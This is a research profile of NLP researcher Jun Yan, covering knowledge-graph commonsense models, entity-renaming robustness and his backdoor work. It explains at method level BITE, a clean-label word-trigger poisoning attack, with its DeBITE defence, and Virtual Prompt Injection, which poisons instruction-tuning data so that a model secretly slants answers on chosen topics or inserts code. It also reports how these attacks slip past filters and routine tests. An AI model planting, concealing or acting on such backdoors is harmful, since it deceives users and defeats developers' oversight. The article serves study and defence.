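# Jun Yan, researcher in natural language processing and language model security

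## Education and early research on commonsense reasoning and robustness, 2015 to 2022

Jun Yan is a computer scientist who works on natural language processing and the security of language models. Yan holds a PhD from the University of Southern California and is a Senior Research Scientist at Google.

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict words, and it can then answer questions or classify text. Fine-tuning is further training of such a model on a smaller dataset for a particular purpose. Instruction tuning is fine-tuning on instructions paired with responses, so that the model learns to follow requests. Yan's later work concerns tampering with these stages of training. Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples to change how the trained model behaves. It can create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input meets a condition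 the attacker has chosen. This condition is called the trigger and may be certain words or a topic.

### Education and internships

Yan's home page lists a Bachelor of Engineering in electronic engineering from Tsinghua University in Beijing (2015 to 2019), with Zhiyuan Liu as adviser. The ACL Anthology, an archive of computational linguistics papers, has an author page for this Jun Yan, separate from those for others with the same name. The earliest entry on that page is a 2018 conference paper, written with Liu and others, on a language model built around sememes, units of meaning smaller than a word.

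In 2019 Yan moved to Los Angeles for a PhD in computer science at the University of Southern California (USC), under Xiang Ren in the Intelligence and Knowledge Discovery (INK) Lab. According to the USC NLP website, the lab works on machine learning that needs few human labels and on language processing guided by stored knowledge. Most of Yan's first papers at USC are in the second area.

Yan also interned at Amazon during the PhD and did most of the work on *AdaTag* (Yan, Zalmout and colleagues, 2021) there, according to a footnote in the paper. AdaTag extracts product attributes from sellers' text, for example "dry" and "sensitive" as the skin types for a moisturiser. Separate models for each attribute cannot share what they learn, while a single model for all attributes tends to blur their differences. AdaTag therefore uses one shared component to read the text and generates a separate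 decoder, the component that marks the answer, for each attribute.

The team trained it on 333,857 products and 32 attributes. On product titles it reached an F1 score of 67.48, against 64.81 for the best competing method. F1 combines the share of extracted values that are correct with the share of correct values the model finds. Most of the gain came from attributes with fewer than 1,000 training examples, where sharing helps most.

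An internship at Meta is plausible but unconfirmed, as the evidence for it is much weaker. It rests on The Org's *Jun Yan*, a profile on a site that collects company organisation charts, which places Yan on a language understanding and question answering team. Yan's home page lists no internships, and none of the five USC papers from 2020 and 2021 gives Meta as an affiliation. The profile also describes Yan as still pursuing the PhD while holding the senior post at Google, so parts of it are out of date.

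### Reasoning over a knowledge graph

People rarely write down what everybody knows. If a language model is trained only on text, its training data may include few sentences stating that printing requires paper. One remedy is a knowledge graph, which stores facts as concepts joined by labelled links, such as (print, Requires, paper). Around 2020, many groups were attaching a public knowledge graph called ConceptNet to language models. They often tested the combination on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life.

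Yan's first contribution was as fifth of six authors on *Scalable Multi-Hop Relational Reasoning for Knowledge-Aware Question Answering* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2020). The paper presented a model named MHGRN (multi-hop graph relation network), which was designed to follow chains of links. In the paper's example, a question mentions a child sitting at a desk, and the answer is "schoolroom". ConceptNet links "child" to "classroom" and "classroom" to "schoolroom", and together these links support the answer.

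Some earlier systems encoded every such chain separately, which soon became unmanageable because the number of chains grows exponentially with their length. Others passed numerical messages between neighbouring concepts, which took less computation but left no chain for a person to inspect. MHGRN passes messages along whole chains and can recover the chain that counted most. The computation it needs grows only linearly with the maximum chain length. With RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, it answered 71.11% of CommonsenseQA test questions correctly.

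MHGRN could use only the links it extracted from ConceptNet. In *Learning Contextualized Knowledge Structures for Commonsense Reasoning*, Yan, Raman and colleagues (2020) addressed two problems with those links: many useful ones are missing, and many of those present are irrelevant to the question. Their model, the Hybrid Graph Network, appeared in a conference volume in 2021. In the paper's running example, the correct answer is "use paper". Choosing it depends on knowing that printing requires paper and that paper is expensive, but the question states neither fact. The links the model extracts from ConceptNet include one between "print" and "use" with the uninformative label RelatedTo.

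For each answer option, the program finds the words in the question and the option that match ConceptNet concepts, then links every question concept to every answer concept in both directions. If ConceptNet already has a relation for a pair, the link uses that relation's vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Otherwise, GPT-2, an older language model that the team had trained further on ConceptNet facts, generates a relation, and the average of the model's internal states becomes the link's vector. In the example, this step supplies links such as (print, Requires, use paper) and (paper, HasProperty, expensive).

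Filling every gap also produces rubbish, including a link between "use" and "expensive". The model therefore gives each link from concept *i* to concept *j* a relevance score $w_{ij}$, which depends on the link's vector and on the text of the question and answer option. It converts the scores into weights:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{w_{ij}}}{\sum_{(s,t)} e^{w_{st}}}$$

The sum in the denominator runs over all links in the graph, so the weights of all the links of an irrelevant concept can shrink towards zero together. A more common design compares only the links that lead into the same concept, which guarantees every concept some influence, even if it entered the graph by mistake.

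Next the model updates each concept's vector from its incoming links, in proportion to their weights, and it repeats the scoring and updating over several layers. It then condenses the graph into one vector, joins that to a vector for the text, computes how plausible each answer option is and picks the one with the highest score. Training minimises the error on the questions plus a constant times the entropy of the link weights, $-\sum A_{ij}\log A_{ij}$. Entropy is high when the weights are spread evenly, so this penalty pushes the model to concentrate weight on a few links.

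With RoBERTa, the Hybrid Graph Network scored 73.64% on CommonsenseQA test questions that the team had set aside. That was about five points higher than fine-tuning RoBERTa without a graph (68.69%) and about one point higher than the closest rival, PathGenerator (72.68%), which also generates missing knowledge. The gain over plain fine-tuning was slightly larger when the team used only 60% of the training data. On CODAH, another commonsense test, both versions of the Hybrid Graph Network did about a point better than RoBERTa alone, while every competing graph method did slightly worse.

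Yan and colleagues also tested whether the model's weighting left it with better facts. For 30 questions, five annotators compared links taken directly from ConceptNet with those that remained after weighting. The share of links they judged generally true rose from 71.64% to 78.51%. Average helpfulness rose from 0.90 to 1.16 on a scale where 1 means related to the question and 2 means leading directly to the answer. The sample was small, and the annotators agreed only moderately about truth and less about helpfulness. More than a fifth of the remaining links were still invalid, so a reader could not simply trust the graph as the reason for an answer.

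Later systems have surpassed these scores, and systems built on larger models were already ahead on the public CommonsenseQA leaderboard of the time. The Hybrid Graph Network reached 77.3% with a stronger language model, ALBERT, while two systems built on the much larger T5 models, with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters, scored 78.1% and 79.1%. The paper called models of that size impractical to fine-tune in an academic setting. In *General Decision Models* (2026), the best result on a sample of 200 CommonsenseQA questions is 91%. This is much higher, although the comparison is not exact because Yan's team used a different sample.

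Researchers have also become more careful about interpreting such scores. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) ran 23 models on four other commonsense benchmarks and on eight tasks that call for similar unstated knowledge. The benchmark scores strongly and consistently predicted performance on only two of the tasks, one about false beliefs and one about whether events are physically plausible. New tests can also still expose gaps. In *BrainBench* (March 2026), the best of eight leading models solved 80.3% of 100 brainteasers that the paper considers trivially easy for people.

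### What happens when the names change

Yan, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *On the Robustness of Reading Comprehension Models to Entity Renaming*, devised a way to tell whether a model's correct answer comes from the passage it was given or from something it already associates with a name. The study, published at a conference in 2022, deals with reading comprehension, where a model receives a question and a passage and must mark the words in the passage that answer the question.

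The team's program looked for answers that name a person, an organisation or a place such as a city or country. It replaced each one with a new name throughout the passage, the question and the answer key. A reader who relies on the passage would answer with the new name. The new names were other answers from the same test set, real names from databases, or random strings of letters. For each of these three types, the team averaged the results over five renamed versions of the test.

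The table gives the results for BERT, a 2018 language model that the team fine-tuned separately on each of five datasets. Each exact-match score is the percentage of questions for which the text the model marked was identical to an accepted answer.

| Dataset | How its makers matched answers to passages | Original names | Names from the same test | Real-world names | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
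| SQuAD | By hand | 81.2 | 78.7 | 78.8 | 76.9 |
| Natural Questions | By hand | 64.4 | 62.0 | 62.1 | 59.0 |
| HotpotQA | By hand | 60.0 | 56.8 | 54.9 | 49.5 |
| SearchQA | Automatically | 69.5 | 53.6 | 50.2 | 23.6 |
| TriviaQA | Automatically | 73.4 | 59.0 | 50.4 | 25.4 |

BERT's score fell by 2.4 points on SQuAD and 23 on TriviaQA when other real-world names replaced the original ones. Yan and colleagues attribute the difference to how the datasets were built. For SQuAD, Natural Questions and HotpotQA, paid workers read the passages and marked the answers. For SearchQA and TriviaQA, a program paired each question with web text that contained the answer string. This method, known as distant supervision, does not guarantee that the text supports the answer. A model trained on such pairs often has no evidence to read, so it may instead learn to choose "Jack Higgins" whenever that name appears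 and the question asks for an author. A backdoor attacker deliberately creates the same sort of association between a trigger and an answer.

The explanation fits the numbers, but the authors offer it as a hypothesis. They compared five existing datasets and did not relabel one of them to isolate the effect. The two fragile datasets also differ from the rest because their passages come from web snippets. Some of the loss may come from the renaming program itself. In a manual check on TriviaQA, its two key steps were right between 87% and 97% of the time, depending on the step and the type of name.

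The middle columns of the table help to separate two causes of the drop. Names borrowed from the same test are familiar in style but break any link between the original name and what the model learned about it. Using them lowered the TriviaQA score by 14.4 points. Switching to real-world names, most of which were not among the names in the training data, lowered it by another 8.6. Replacing place names caused the largest drop, 36.3 points on TriviaQA, compared with 19 for names of people. The team suggests that the model was trained on too few place names. TriviaQA's training set has about 12,000 of them and 54,000 names of people. The origin of the new names also affected the results. BERT scored 54.6 on TriviaQA questions about people when the new names came from the United States and 44.8 when they came from China.

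A larger version of BERT lost just as much performance as the standard one. SpanBERT, which is trained to fill in whole missing phrases, did better and scored 63.1 on TriviaQA with real-world names. Further training SpanBERT to predict missing names improved its results on the two fragile datasets a little more, though some of the gains were not statistically significant.

Yan was also third author of *RockNER* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2021), a related study of programs that find and classify names in text. The best program's F1 score fell from 92.4 to 58.5 after the researchers changed both the names and the surrounding words.

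Changing names still affects newer models, though usually less. In *MemoReason* (2026), replacing only the names in a document lowered the accuracy of one 7-billion-parameter model from 58.25% to 54.47%. A related model of the same size that reasons at length before answering showed no significant drop. Larger models are still affected. In a test from *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (2026) with 508 questions about scenes between named characters, changing the names but not the dialogue or plot lowered the scores of four models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.8-Max, by between 3.5 and 9.7 points.

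## Backdoors in text classifiers and a defence against them, 2022 to 2023

After studying accidental associations in training data in the entity renaming study, Yan turned to ones that an attacker plants on purpose. In *BITE*, Yan, Gupta and Ren (2022) asked whether an attacker could plant a backdoor in a text classifier through training examples that read naturally and carry correct labels. Vansh Gupta was at the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi. The first version of the paper covered two tasks, sentiment analysis and hate speech detection, and the version they presented at a computational linguistics conference in Toronto in July 2023 covers four.

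A text classifier sorts texts into categories, such as positive and negative film reviews. Developers often train classifiers on data from public collections or from websites where anyone can post, which gives an attacker a chance to tamper with the data. In one of the paper's examples, an attacker could get any email past a backdoored phishing filter by rewriting the email to contain the trigger. The attacker in this scenario can alter some of the training data and later send text to the finished classifier, but cannot control the training itself.

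### Hiding the trigger in ordinary words

Most earlier attacks on text classifiers were easy to notice. Many inserted a fixed word or sentence, called a trigger, regardless of context. Many also changed labels. For example, an attacker would add the trigger to a negative review and label it positive, so that the model learned to classify reviews with the trigger as positive regardless of the rest of the text. Anyone who checked the labels could find the error.

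An attacker who doesn't change the labels avoids that risk but has a harder task. When a positive review is labelled positive, the model can predict the label from the review's other words, so it is less likely to learn to rely on the trigger.

Two earlier attacks had tried to make the altered text less conspicuous. The style attack rewrites sentences in a biblical style, and the syntactic attack gives them an uncommon grammatical structure. BITE uses many ordinary words as its trigger. The attacker edits a few examples that already have the desired label, say positive reviews, so that certain common words appear with that label more often than expected by chance. The model learns to treat these words as signs of a positive review. When several of them appear together in a negative review, the model can label it positive despite its content. Some words appear more often with one label even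 before anyone tampers with the data, and BITE builds on this imbalance.

### How well the attack worked

Yan and colleagues compared the three attacks on four datasets. One, SST-2, contains sentences from film reviews, labelled positive or negative. The other three contain, respectively, forum posts labelled as hate speech or not, tweets sorted into four emotions, and questions sorted into six types. The training sets ranged from 3,257 to 7,703 examples, and the attacker altered 1% of them, which came to 69 sentences for SST-2. The classifier was BERT-Base, the standard version of BERT.

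The main measure was the attack success rate, the share of triggered test inputs on which a backdoored model gives the attacker's chosen output. On SST-2, the team added the trigger to negative test sentences and counted how many the model classified as positive. BITE succeeded on 62.8% of them, the syntactic attack on 30.9% and the style attack on 17.0%. Accuracy on clean text was 91.8% with BITE and 91.3% without an attack. This difference is within the normal variation between training runs, so a developer who tested the model only on ordinary reviews would see nothing wrong.

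BITE also succeeded more often on the tweets, at 47.6% compared with 33.2% for the syntactic attack. It had almost no advantage on hate speech (79.1% compared with 78.3%). A larger version of BERT was about as vulnerable as the standard one. On the question dataset, BITE succeeded against the larger model 53.8% of the time, compared with 33.5% for the syntactic attack.

BITE's advantage was greatest when the attacker could alter very little data. With 5% of SST-2 altered, its success rate rose only to 66.2%, while the syntactic attack reached 49.9% and the style attack 31.5%.

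The results are more mixed on whether the altered text reads naturally. The team assessed altered SST-2 sentences with an automatic grammar checker and paid annotators.

| Attack | Sentences the grammar checker accepted | Annotators' success at spotting altered sentences (F1) | Similarity to the original meaning (1 to 3) | Sentences that kept their original label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 79% | 0.57 | 2.11 | 80% |
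| BITE | 60% | 0.61 | 2.21 | 78% |
| Syntactic | 39% | 0.71 | 1.84 | 62% |

A lower F1 score means the altered sentences were harder to spot. BITE stayed closest to the original meaning, but the style attack produced more natural text on the first two measures. The grammar checker rejected two in five of BITE's sentences, so its text is natural only compared with that of cruder attacks. The human samples were small, with 30 to 60 altered sentences per attack for each measure.

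The last column affects how to read the success rates. If an edit turns a negative review into a positive one, a model that labels it positive is correct, but the case still counts as a success for the attacker. This applied to roughly a fifth of BITE's sentences and a larger share of the syntactic attack's. *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reports that a model trained on untampered SST-2 data still gave the attacker's chosen label to 16.9% of the test sentences rewritten by the syntactic attack. Even a perfect defence would therefore not reduce that attack's measured success rate to zero.

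### DeBITE: removing words that predict a label too well

The paper's defence, DeBITE, looks for the imbalance that the attack creates. It uses the z-score, a standard statistic that earlier researchers had applied to accidental associations in language datasets. For a word $w$ and a given label, the target,

$$z(w) = \frac{\hat{p}(\text{target}\mid w) - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/f[w]}}$$

Here $p_0$ is the share of all training examples that have the target label, $f[w]$ is the number of examples that contain the word, and $\hat{p}(\text{target}\mid w)$ is the share of those examples that have the label. The numerator is the difference between the two shares, and the denominator is the typical size of that difference if the word were unrelated to the label.

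Suppose half of all examples are positive, and a word occurs in 100 examples, of which 70 are positive. Then

$$z = \frac{0.7 - 0.5}{\sqrt{0.25/100}} = \frac{0.2}{0.05} = 4$$

DeBITE removes words that score above 3, so it would remove this one. If the word occurred in only 10 examples, 7 of them positive, it would score about 1.3 and DeBITE would keep it. The proportion is the same in both cases, but a 7 to 3 split can easily happen by chance.

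DeBITE scores each word against every label and keeps the word's highest score. It then deletes all words that score above a threshold from the training texts and trains the classifier on what remains. The defender doesn't need to know which label the attacker chose.

Ordinary words can also have high z-scores. "Dull" may occur mostly in negative reviews because reviewers use it to complain, and tampering can produce the same z-score. A lower threshold removes more planted words but also more useful ones. Yan and colleagues chose a threshold of 3 based on how much accuracy on clean text they were willing to lose.

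They tested DeBITE and five existing defences on SST-2 with 5% of the training data altered. The table gives each attack's success rate as a percentage.

| Defence | Method | Style | Syntactic | BITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 31.5 | 49.9 | 66.2 |
| ONION | Deletes words that make a sentence less fluent | 35.8 | 57.0 | 60.3 |
| STRIP | Rejects inputs based on how the prediction reacts to changed words | 30.7 | 52.4 | 62.9 |
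| RAP | Uses the same principle as STRIP with a different test | 26.7 | 47.8 | 63.2 |
| CUBE | Removes training examples that look unusual inside the model | 31.5 | 49.9 | 66.2 |
| BKI | Removes training examples with words that strongly affect predictions | 27.8 | 48.4 | 65.3 |
| DeBITE | Deletes words closely tied to one label from the training data | 27.9 | 33.9 | 56.7 |

DeBITE was the best defence against BITE and the syntactic attack. Against the style attack, RAP did slightly better than DeBITE, and BKI matched DeBITE. DeBITE lowered accuracy on clean data by about one point, while ONION lowered it by three to four.

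However, all six defences were weak, even though DeBITE was the best of them. BITE, the attack it was designed to stop, still succeeded 56.7% of the time. Some of these successes may be sentences whose meaning had changed, but probably not most of them. DeBITE also leaves words that score just under 3 in the data, and BITE relies on many words at once. The paper acknowledges that the remaining success rates are too high to ignore and calls for better defences.

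The stronger result is the 16-point drop for the syntactic attack, which DeBITE was not built to counter. That attack uses grammar as its trigger, but the altered sentences tend to share certain words, which a word count can detect. CUBE failed completely, although it had worked in earlier research on attacks that changed labels. Yan and colleagues suggest that altered examples look unusual inside the model only when their labels are wrong.

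He and colleagues obtained much larger reductions with the same statistic under different conditions. Their defence discards whole training examples that contain words or grammatical patterns with extreme scores. In their main tests the attacker altered 20% of the data and changed the labels, which makes the planted associations stand out far more. On SST-2 the defence cut the syntactic attack's success from 95.9% to 29.7%, not far above the 16.9% for an untampered model. The defence almost completely stopped attacks that inserted fixed words or sentences.

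On a dataset of news articles, however, the syntactic attack still succeeded 99.5% of the time after the same defence removed about 92% of its altered examples. The altered examples the defence missed made up only about 2% of the training data.

### Reasons for publishing and stated limits

Publishing an attack can help attackers as well as defenders, and the team also released its code and data. In the ethics statement of *BITE*, the team says it aims to make developers more careful with untrusted training data and to encourage research on defences. It argues that many obstacles prevent real harm, including the strict conditions the attack requires and the narrow type of task, and that DeBITE can reduce the risk further.

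The paper's stated limitations partly support this argument. The main version of BITE needs word counts for the whole training set. When the attacker could see only the examples they were contributing, success on SST-2 fell from 62.8% to 32.3%, and BITE did worse than the syntactic attack on hate speech and tweets. The paper also defines stealth from the viewpoint of a developer who reads some of the data. A more thorough developer who checks word distributions or runs a backdoor detector on the model might discover the attack.

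The team tested the attack only on short single sentences and medium-sized datasets, so the results do not show whether it would be weaker on long documents or large datasets. The team also did not test models that write text, which Yan studied next in work on Virtual Prompt Injection.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that the number of altered examples an attacker needs stays roughly constant as the training data grows. It studied large language models and other kinds of trigger, so the finding may not apply to BITE. If it did, the number of sentences the attacker altered (69) would be a better guide to the danger than their share of the training data (1%).

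### What later surveys report about defences

Surveys from 2025 and 2026 describe the same weaknesses that appeared in the DeBITE experiments. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2025) concludes that fluency-based filters such as ONION work against inserted words but are insufficient against triggers made of whole sentences or grammatical structures. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023, published in a journal in 2025) finds that defences which inspect individual inputs are largely ineffective against style and syntactic attacks.

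Specialised vocabulary creates a similar problem. *SCOUT* (2025) introduced three attacks that use medical terms as triggers in healthcare text, where such terms attract no attention. It also proposed a defence that measures how strongly individual words push a model towards a particular label. The reasoning is close to that behind DeBITE, which only counts words and does not examine the model's predictions.

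Some newer defences have much better reported figures, but often against easier attacks. In Cheng and colleagues' review, the most successful defence cut an attack's success rate from 100% to 1%, but that attack inserted one rare, meaningless word and altered 10% of the data. Cheng and colleagues warn that most defences have proved effective only in specific scenarios. They also list BITE's success rate as 62.8%, below most other attacks, many of which exceed 90%. That ranking is misleading because the BITE figure matches the original result with 1% of the data altered, while the review's own tests altered 10%.

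*SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) examined how researchers had tested defences in 183 papers, most of them about images. It found that researchers had largely overlooked attacks with correct labels, and had tested only about 58% of the defences against an attacker who knew about the defence and adapted to it. Yan and colleagues did not test DeBITE against such an attacker either. In Abad and colleagues' own experiments on one set of photographs, the defences that best suppressed an attack with correct labels also reduced the model's clean accuracy to below 10%. DeBITE reduces clean accuracy by only one point, but it also provides little protection by comparison.

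Attacks in which poisoned examples keep their correct labels also remain a gap in research on text. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes them as harder to carry out and underexplored, and Eralp and Gürsoy's *Backdoor attacks in text classification* (2026) still classes them as an emerging issue. Zhou and colleagues add that many defences have been tested only on simple classification tasks, so their value for models that generate text is uncertain.

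## Instruction-tuning data and Virtual Prompt Injection at Samsung, 2023 to 2024

Yan began working on models that write text during an internship in Hongxia Jin's group at Samsung Research America, which led to three papers in 2023. Yan led the paper on Virtual Prompt Injection (VPI), with Vikas Yadav and Shiyang Li of Samsung as joint second authors. Li jointly led *AlpaGasus*, a study of how to select training data, with Lichang Chen, an intern from the University of Maryland. Li also led the third paper, a test of how well models follow instructions. Yan's home page lists *AlpaGasus* and the VPI paper as 2024 conference publications.

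### AlpaGasus and a test of instruction following

In 2023 Stanford University released Alpaca, a version of Meta's LLaMA model tuned on 52,002 examples of instructions and responses. An older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, had written the responses, and many were wrong or irrelevant. In *AlpaGasus*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to score the accuracy of each response from 0 to 5. They kept the 9,229 examples that scored at least 4.5, about 18% of the data, and trained LLaMA on those alone. Training the version with 7 billion parameters (7B) took 14 minutes instead of 80.

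GPT-4 compared the two models' answers on four sets of test instructions and rated AlpaGasus higher on all four. GPT-4 and ChatGPT come from the same company and may favour the same kind of answer, so the human comparison is more convincing. Three people compared the 13B versions' answers to 160 instructions. By majority vote, AlpaGasus won 63 times, tied 64 and lost 33. A model trained on 9,000 randomly chosen examples did worse than AlpaGasus, so the improvement came from the choice of examples, not the smaller dataset.

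Filtering lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, from 40.86% to 38.78% for the 7B model and from 47.89% to 46.12% for the 13B model. Scores on three other benchmarks rose by less than a point each. The filter removed 88% of the coding examples, compared with 82% of all examples, and AlpaGasus showed no advantage over Alpaca in coding. Chen and colleagues concluded that training data should stay balanced across skills.

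Scores like these do not show whether a model is following an instruction or repeating a pattern from training. *Instruction-following Evaluation through Verbalizer Manipulation* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2023) separates the two by changing the words that models must use as labels. An unnatural instruction might require the label "negative" for a favourable film review. The team tested four families of models on nine datasets. The strongest models did well with meaningless labels, but even GPT-4 did about as well as random guessing when the instructions swapped the usual labels. *Instruction-Following Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) applies the same method to models that process images as well as text.

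### How Virtual Prompt Injection works

In *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023) studied how an attacker who supplies instruction-tuning examples could manipulate a model's answers. In their main example, a user asks for an analysis of Joe Biden's health care plan, and the backdoored model answers as if the user had also told it to describe Biden negatively. This extra instruction, the virtual prompt, is not in the user's request. The model behaves normally on other subjects.

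More formally, let $X_t$ be the set of requests that fit the trigger, here those about Biden, and let $p$ be the virtual prompt. The attacker wants the model $M$ to answer a request $x$ as follows:

$$M(x) = \begin{cases} \text{response to } x \text{ combined with } p & \text{if } x \in X_t \\ \text{response to } x & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The attacker can add a small amount of instruction-tuning data, for example by publishing a dataset or working as a data annotator, but does not control the training or the finished model. The developer uses the data in good faith, and users ask the model ordinary questions. In a footnote, Yan and colleagues add that the developer could be the attacker. Such a developer might prefer VPI to a hidden written instruction, which users could extract from the model or reviewers could find in its logs.

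Prompt injection at the time of use places the malicious instruction in the model's input, where a filter can look for it. A user may type the instruction, or the model may read it in a document such as a web page. With VPI, the attacker does nothing after training, and the input contains nothing suspicious.

In another footnote, the team says that VPI is strictly a "targeted poisoning attack" and that they use the word "backdoor" loosely. Unlike in BITE, the trigger in VPI is the subject of the request, so users unknowingly activate it themselves.

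The team created the poisoned data by pairing ordinary requests about the topic with responses that followed the virtual prompt, leaving out the prompt itself.

### What the attack achieved

In the main experiments, the team poisoned 1% of Alpaca's training data (520 examples) and trained the 7B model on it. They then gave the model 200 new requests about each topic, and ChatGPT rated each answer as positive, neutral or negative towards the topic. The table shows the percentage of negative answers.

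| Topic | Clean Alpaca | Clean Alpaca with an open instruction to be negative | Alpaca with VPI | text-davinci-003 with an open instruction to be negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | 0.0 | 11.0 | 44.5 | 44.0 |
| OpenAI | 6.0 | 21.0 | 72.0 | 76.5 |
| Abortion | 10.0 | 25.5 | 32.0 | 34.0 |

VPI had a stronger effect than explicitly telling the clean model to be negative. Alpaca followed that instruction poorly, while the poisoned examples showed it how to respond. The team used text-davinci-003 to write the poisoned responses and treated its results as an approximate upper limit, which VPI nearly reached. The change was smallest for abortion. Yan and colleagues suggest that LLaMA had already been trained on a great deal of debate about abortion but little about OpenAI, so its responses about OpenAI were easier to change.

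Virtual Prompt Injection could also make the model more positive, but there was less room for change. The share of positive answers rose from 82.5% to 93.0% for Biden and from 35.5% to 73.0% for abortion.

Routine tests would probably miss the attack. GPT-4 rated answers to general requests at an average of 5.1 out of 10 for the clean model and 5.0 for the model steered against Biden. Answers on related topics also changed little. The largest side effect was in the model steered against OpenAI, whose share of negative answers about DeepMind rose by 5.3 percentage points. Ratings for answers about Biden fell from 7.3 to 5.3, but a developer would have to know to test that topic. When the team read the answers, they found the bias hard to recognise without consulting other sources.

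The team also trained a model to add a harmless marker, a line that prints a fixed message, whenever it wrote Python code. The marker appeared in 39.6% of answers to a set of 164 Python problems and in 3.0% of answers to Java problems. The model's ability to solve the problems did not suffer. However, text-davinci-003 added the marker 95.7% of the time when explicitly told to, so VPI was much further from the upper limit than in the sentiment tests. Yan and colleagues suggest that the marker was harder to learn because it was unrelated to the request and could appear anywhere in the code.

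Much less poisoned data was enough to change the answers about Biden. With 52 poisoned examples, 0.1% of the data, 40% of the answers were negative. Using more than 520 poisoned examples did not increase the effect. Some test requests were for plain facts or Biden's achievements, which left little opportunity for criticism.

Negative steering worked about equally well on the 7B and 13B models, but the coding marker appeared less often in the 13B model's answers. The team suggests that larger models may be better at ignoring irrelevant material in their training data. They also tested models of up to 65B with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small number of added parameters. The share of negative answers about Biden rose from 33.0% in the 7B model to 40.5% in the 65B model, and the share about abortion rose from 16.0% to 28.0%.

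Developers can also use the same technique for legitimate purposes. When the team used it to make Alpaca reason step by step, the model's accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from 5.5% to 15.5%.

### Filtering the data and asking for unbiased answers

For their main defence, Yan and colleagues used the ChatGPT scoring method and cut-off that Chen and colleagues had used in AlpaGasus. A poisoned response answers a request that includes the virtual prompt, but the training data pairs it with only the original request. The response therefore fits that request badly, and ChatGPT tends to give it a low score.

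The table shows how much poisoned data remained after filtering. The shares come from the paper, and the approximate numbers are calculated from them. Each dataset originally contained 520 poisoned examples, or 1% of the data.

| Aim of the poisoning | Poisoned share after filtering | Poisoned examples left |
|---|---|---|
| Negative about OpenAI | 0.03% | 3 |
| Coding marker | 0.07% | 6 |
| Positive about OpenAI | 0.13% | 12 |
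| Negative about Biden | 0.15% | 14 |
| Negative about abortion | 0.70% | 64 |
| Positive about abortion | 0.90% | 83 |
| Positive about Biden | 1.14% | 106 |

Filtering reduced the effect to about the level of a clean model in the first four cases, but helped less in the other three. It failed most clearly with positive steering on Biden, where it removed about 80% of the poisoned examples but 82% of the whole dataset, so it was no better at finding poisoned examples than random deletion. This is probably because clean Alpaca already gave mostly positive answers about Biden, so slightly more flattering ones looked normal.

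Filtering at this cut-off also removes more than four-fifths of the training examples, and the AlpaGasus results suggest that the model loses some general knowledge as a result.

The team also tried adding a request for accurate, unbiased answers to every input. This had almost no effect on sentiment and a limited effect on the coding marker. It worked better on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a stronger model that the team poisoned through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Negative answers about Biden fell from 29% to 12%, but the rate for a clean model was 0.5%. Yan and colleagues conclude that defenses applied when a model is used may not be enough to undo a backdoor planted during training.

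### The case for publishing, and the paper's limits

In their ethics statement, Yan and colleagues acknowledge that others could use VPI to spread biased or false information. They argue that studying such weaknesses openly helps researchers understand the threat and develop defences. They describe their method as a simple demonstration, not a complete attack recipe.

The main obstacle they identify for an attacker is getting poisoned examples into the instruction-tuning data. They also call the threat practical, since developers often use third-party data to save money. The difficulty therefore depends on the developer, because one who downloads a public dataset is easier to reach than one who produces data privately and checks it.

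Yan and his co-authors list three main limitations. They tested only a few topics and tasks, and they expect the difficulty of planting a virtual prompt to depend on how complex the prompt and its trigger are. They had enough computing power to fully fine-tune only the 7B and 13B models. They measured success with ChatGPT's sentiment ratings and a text search for the coding marker, methods that would not suit every other kind of attack.

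### Does the number or the share of poisoned examples matter?

The VPI experiments on poisoning rates all used a dataset of about 52,000 examples, so the number of poisoned examples and their share of the data rose together. The results therefore can't show whether an attacker needs to poison a fixed number of examples or a fixed share. Larger datasets offer some protection only if the attacker needs a fixed share.

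The filtering results suggest that the number of negative examples about Biden matters more than their share of the data. After filtering, about 14 remained, making up 0.15% of the data, and the attack no longer worked. Without filtering, 52 examples made up only 0.1% of the data, but the attack still produced 40% negative answers. However, the filter may have removed the most heavily biased examples first, which would also have weakened the attack.

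*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* provides much stronger evidence. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters from scratch. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, while 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed. They did not test whether backdoors planted in the first stage of training would survive the later stages that commercial models go through, though further training on clean text weakened one backdoor in their experiments.

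Work from 2026 shows that this rule has limits. In *SilentCall* (2026), Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues studied agents, which are language models that carry out tasks over several steps, often with tools. They also found that the number of poisoned examples mattered and not the share, but no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750. In *Phantom Transfer* (2026), Draganov, Dur and colleagues found that the success of a different kind of poisoning did depend on the share. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), the trigger worked on at most 1.4% of prompts when poisoned data made up 0.01% or less of the training text, based on a single training run at each level.

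The poisoned share also affects a model's general quality. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) found that models became steadily worse at predicting clean text as that share rose. They did not measure whether backdoors worked.

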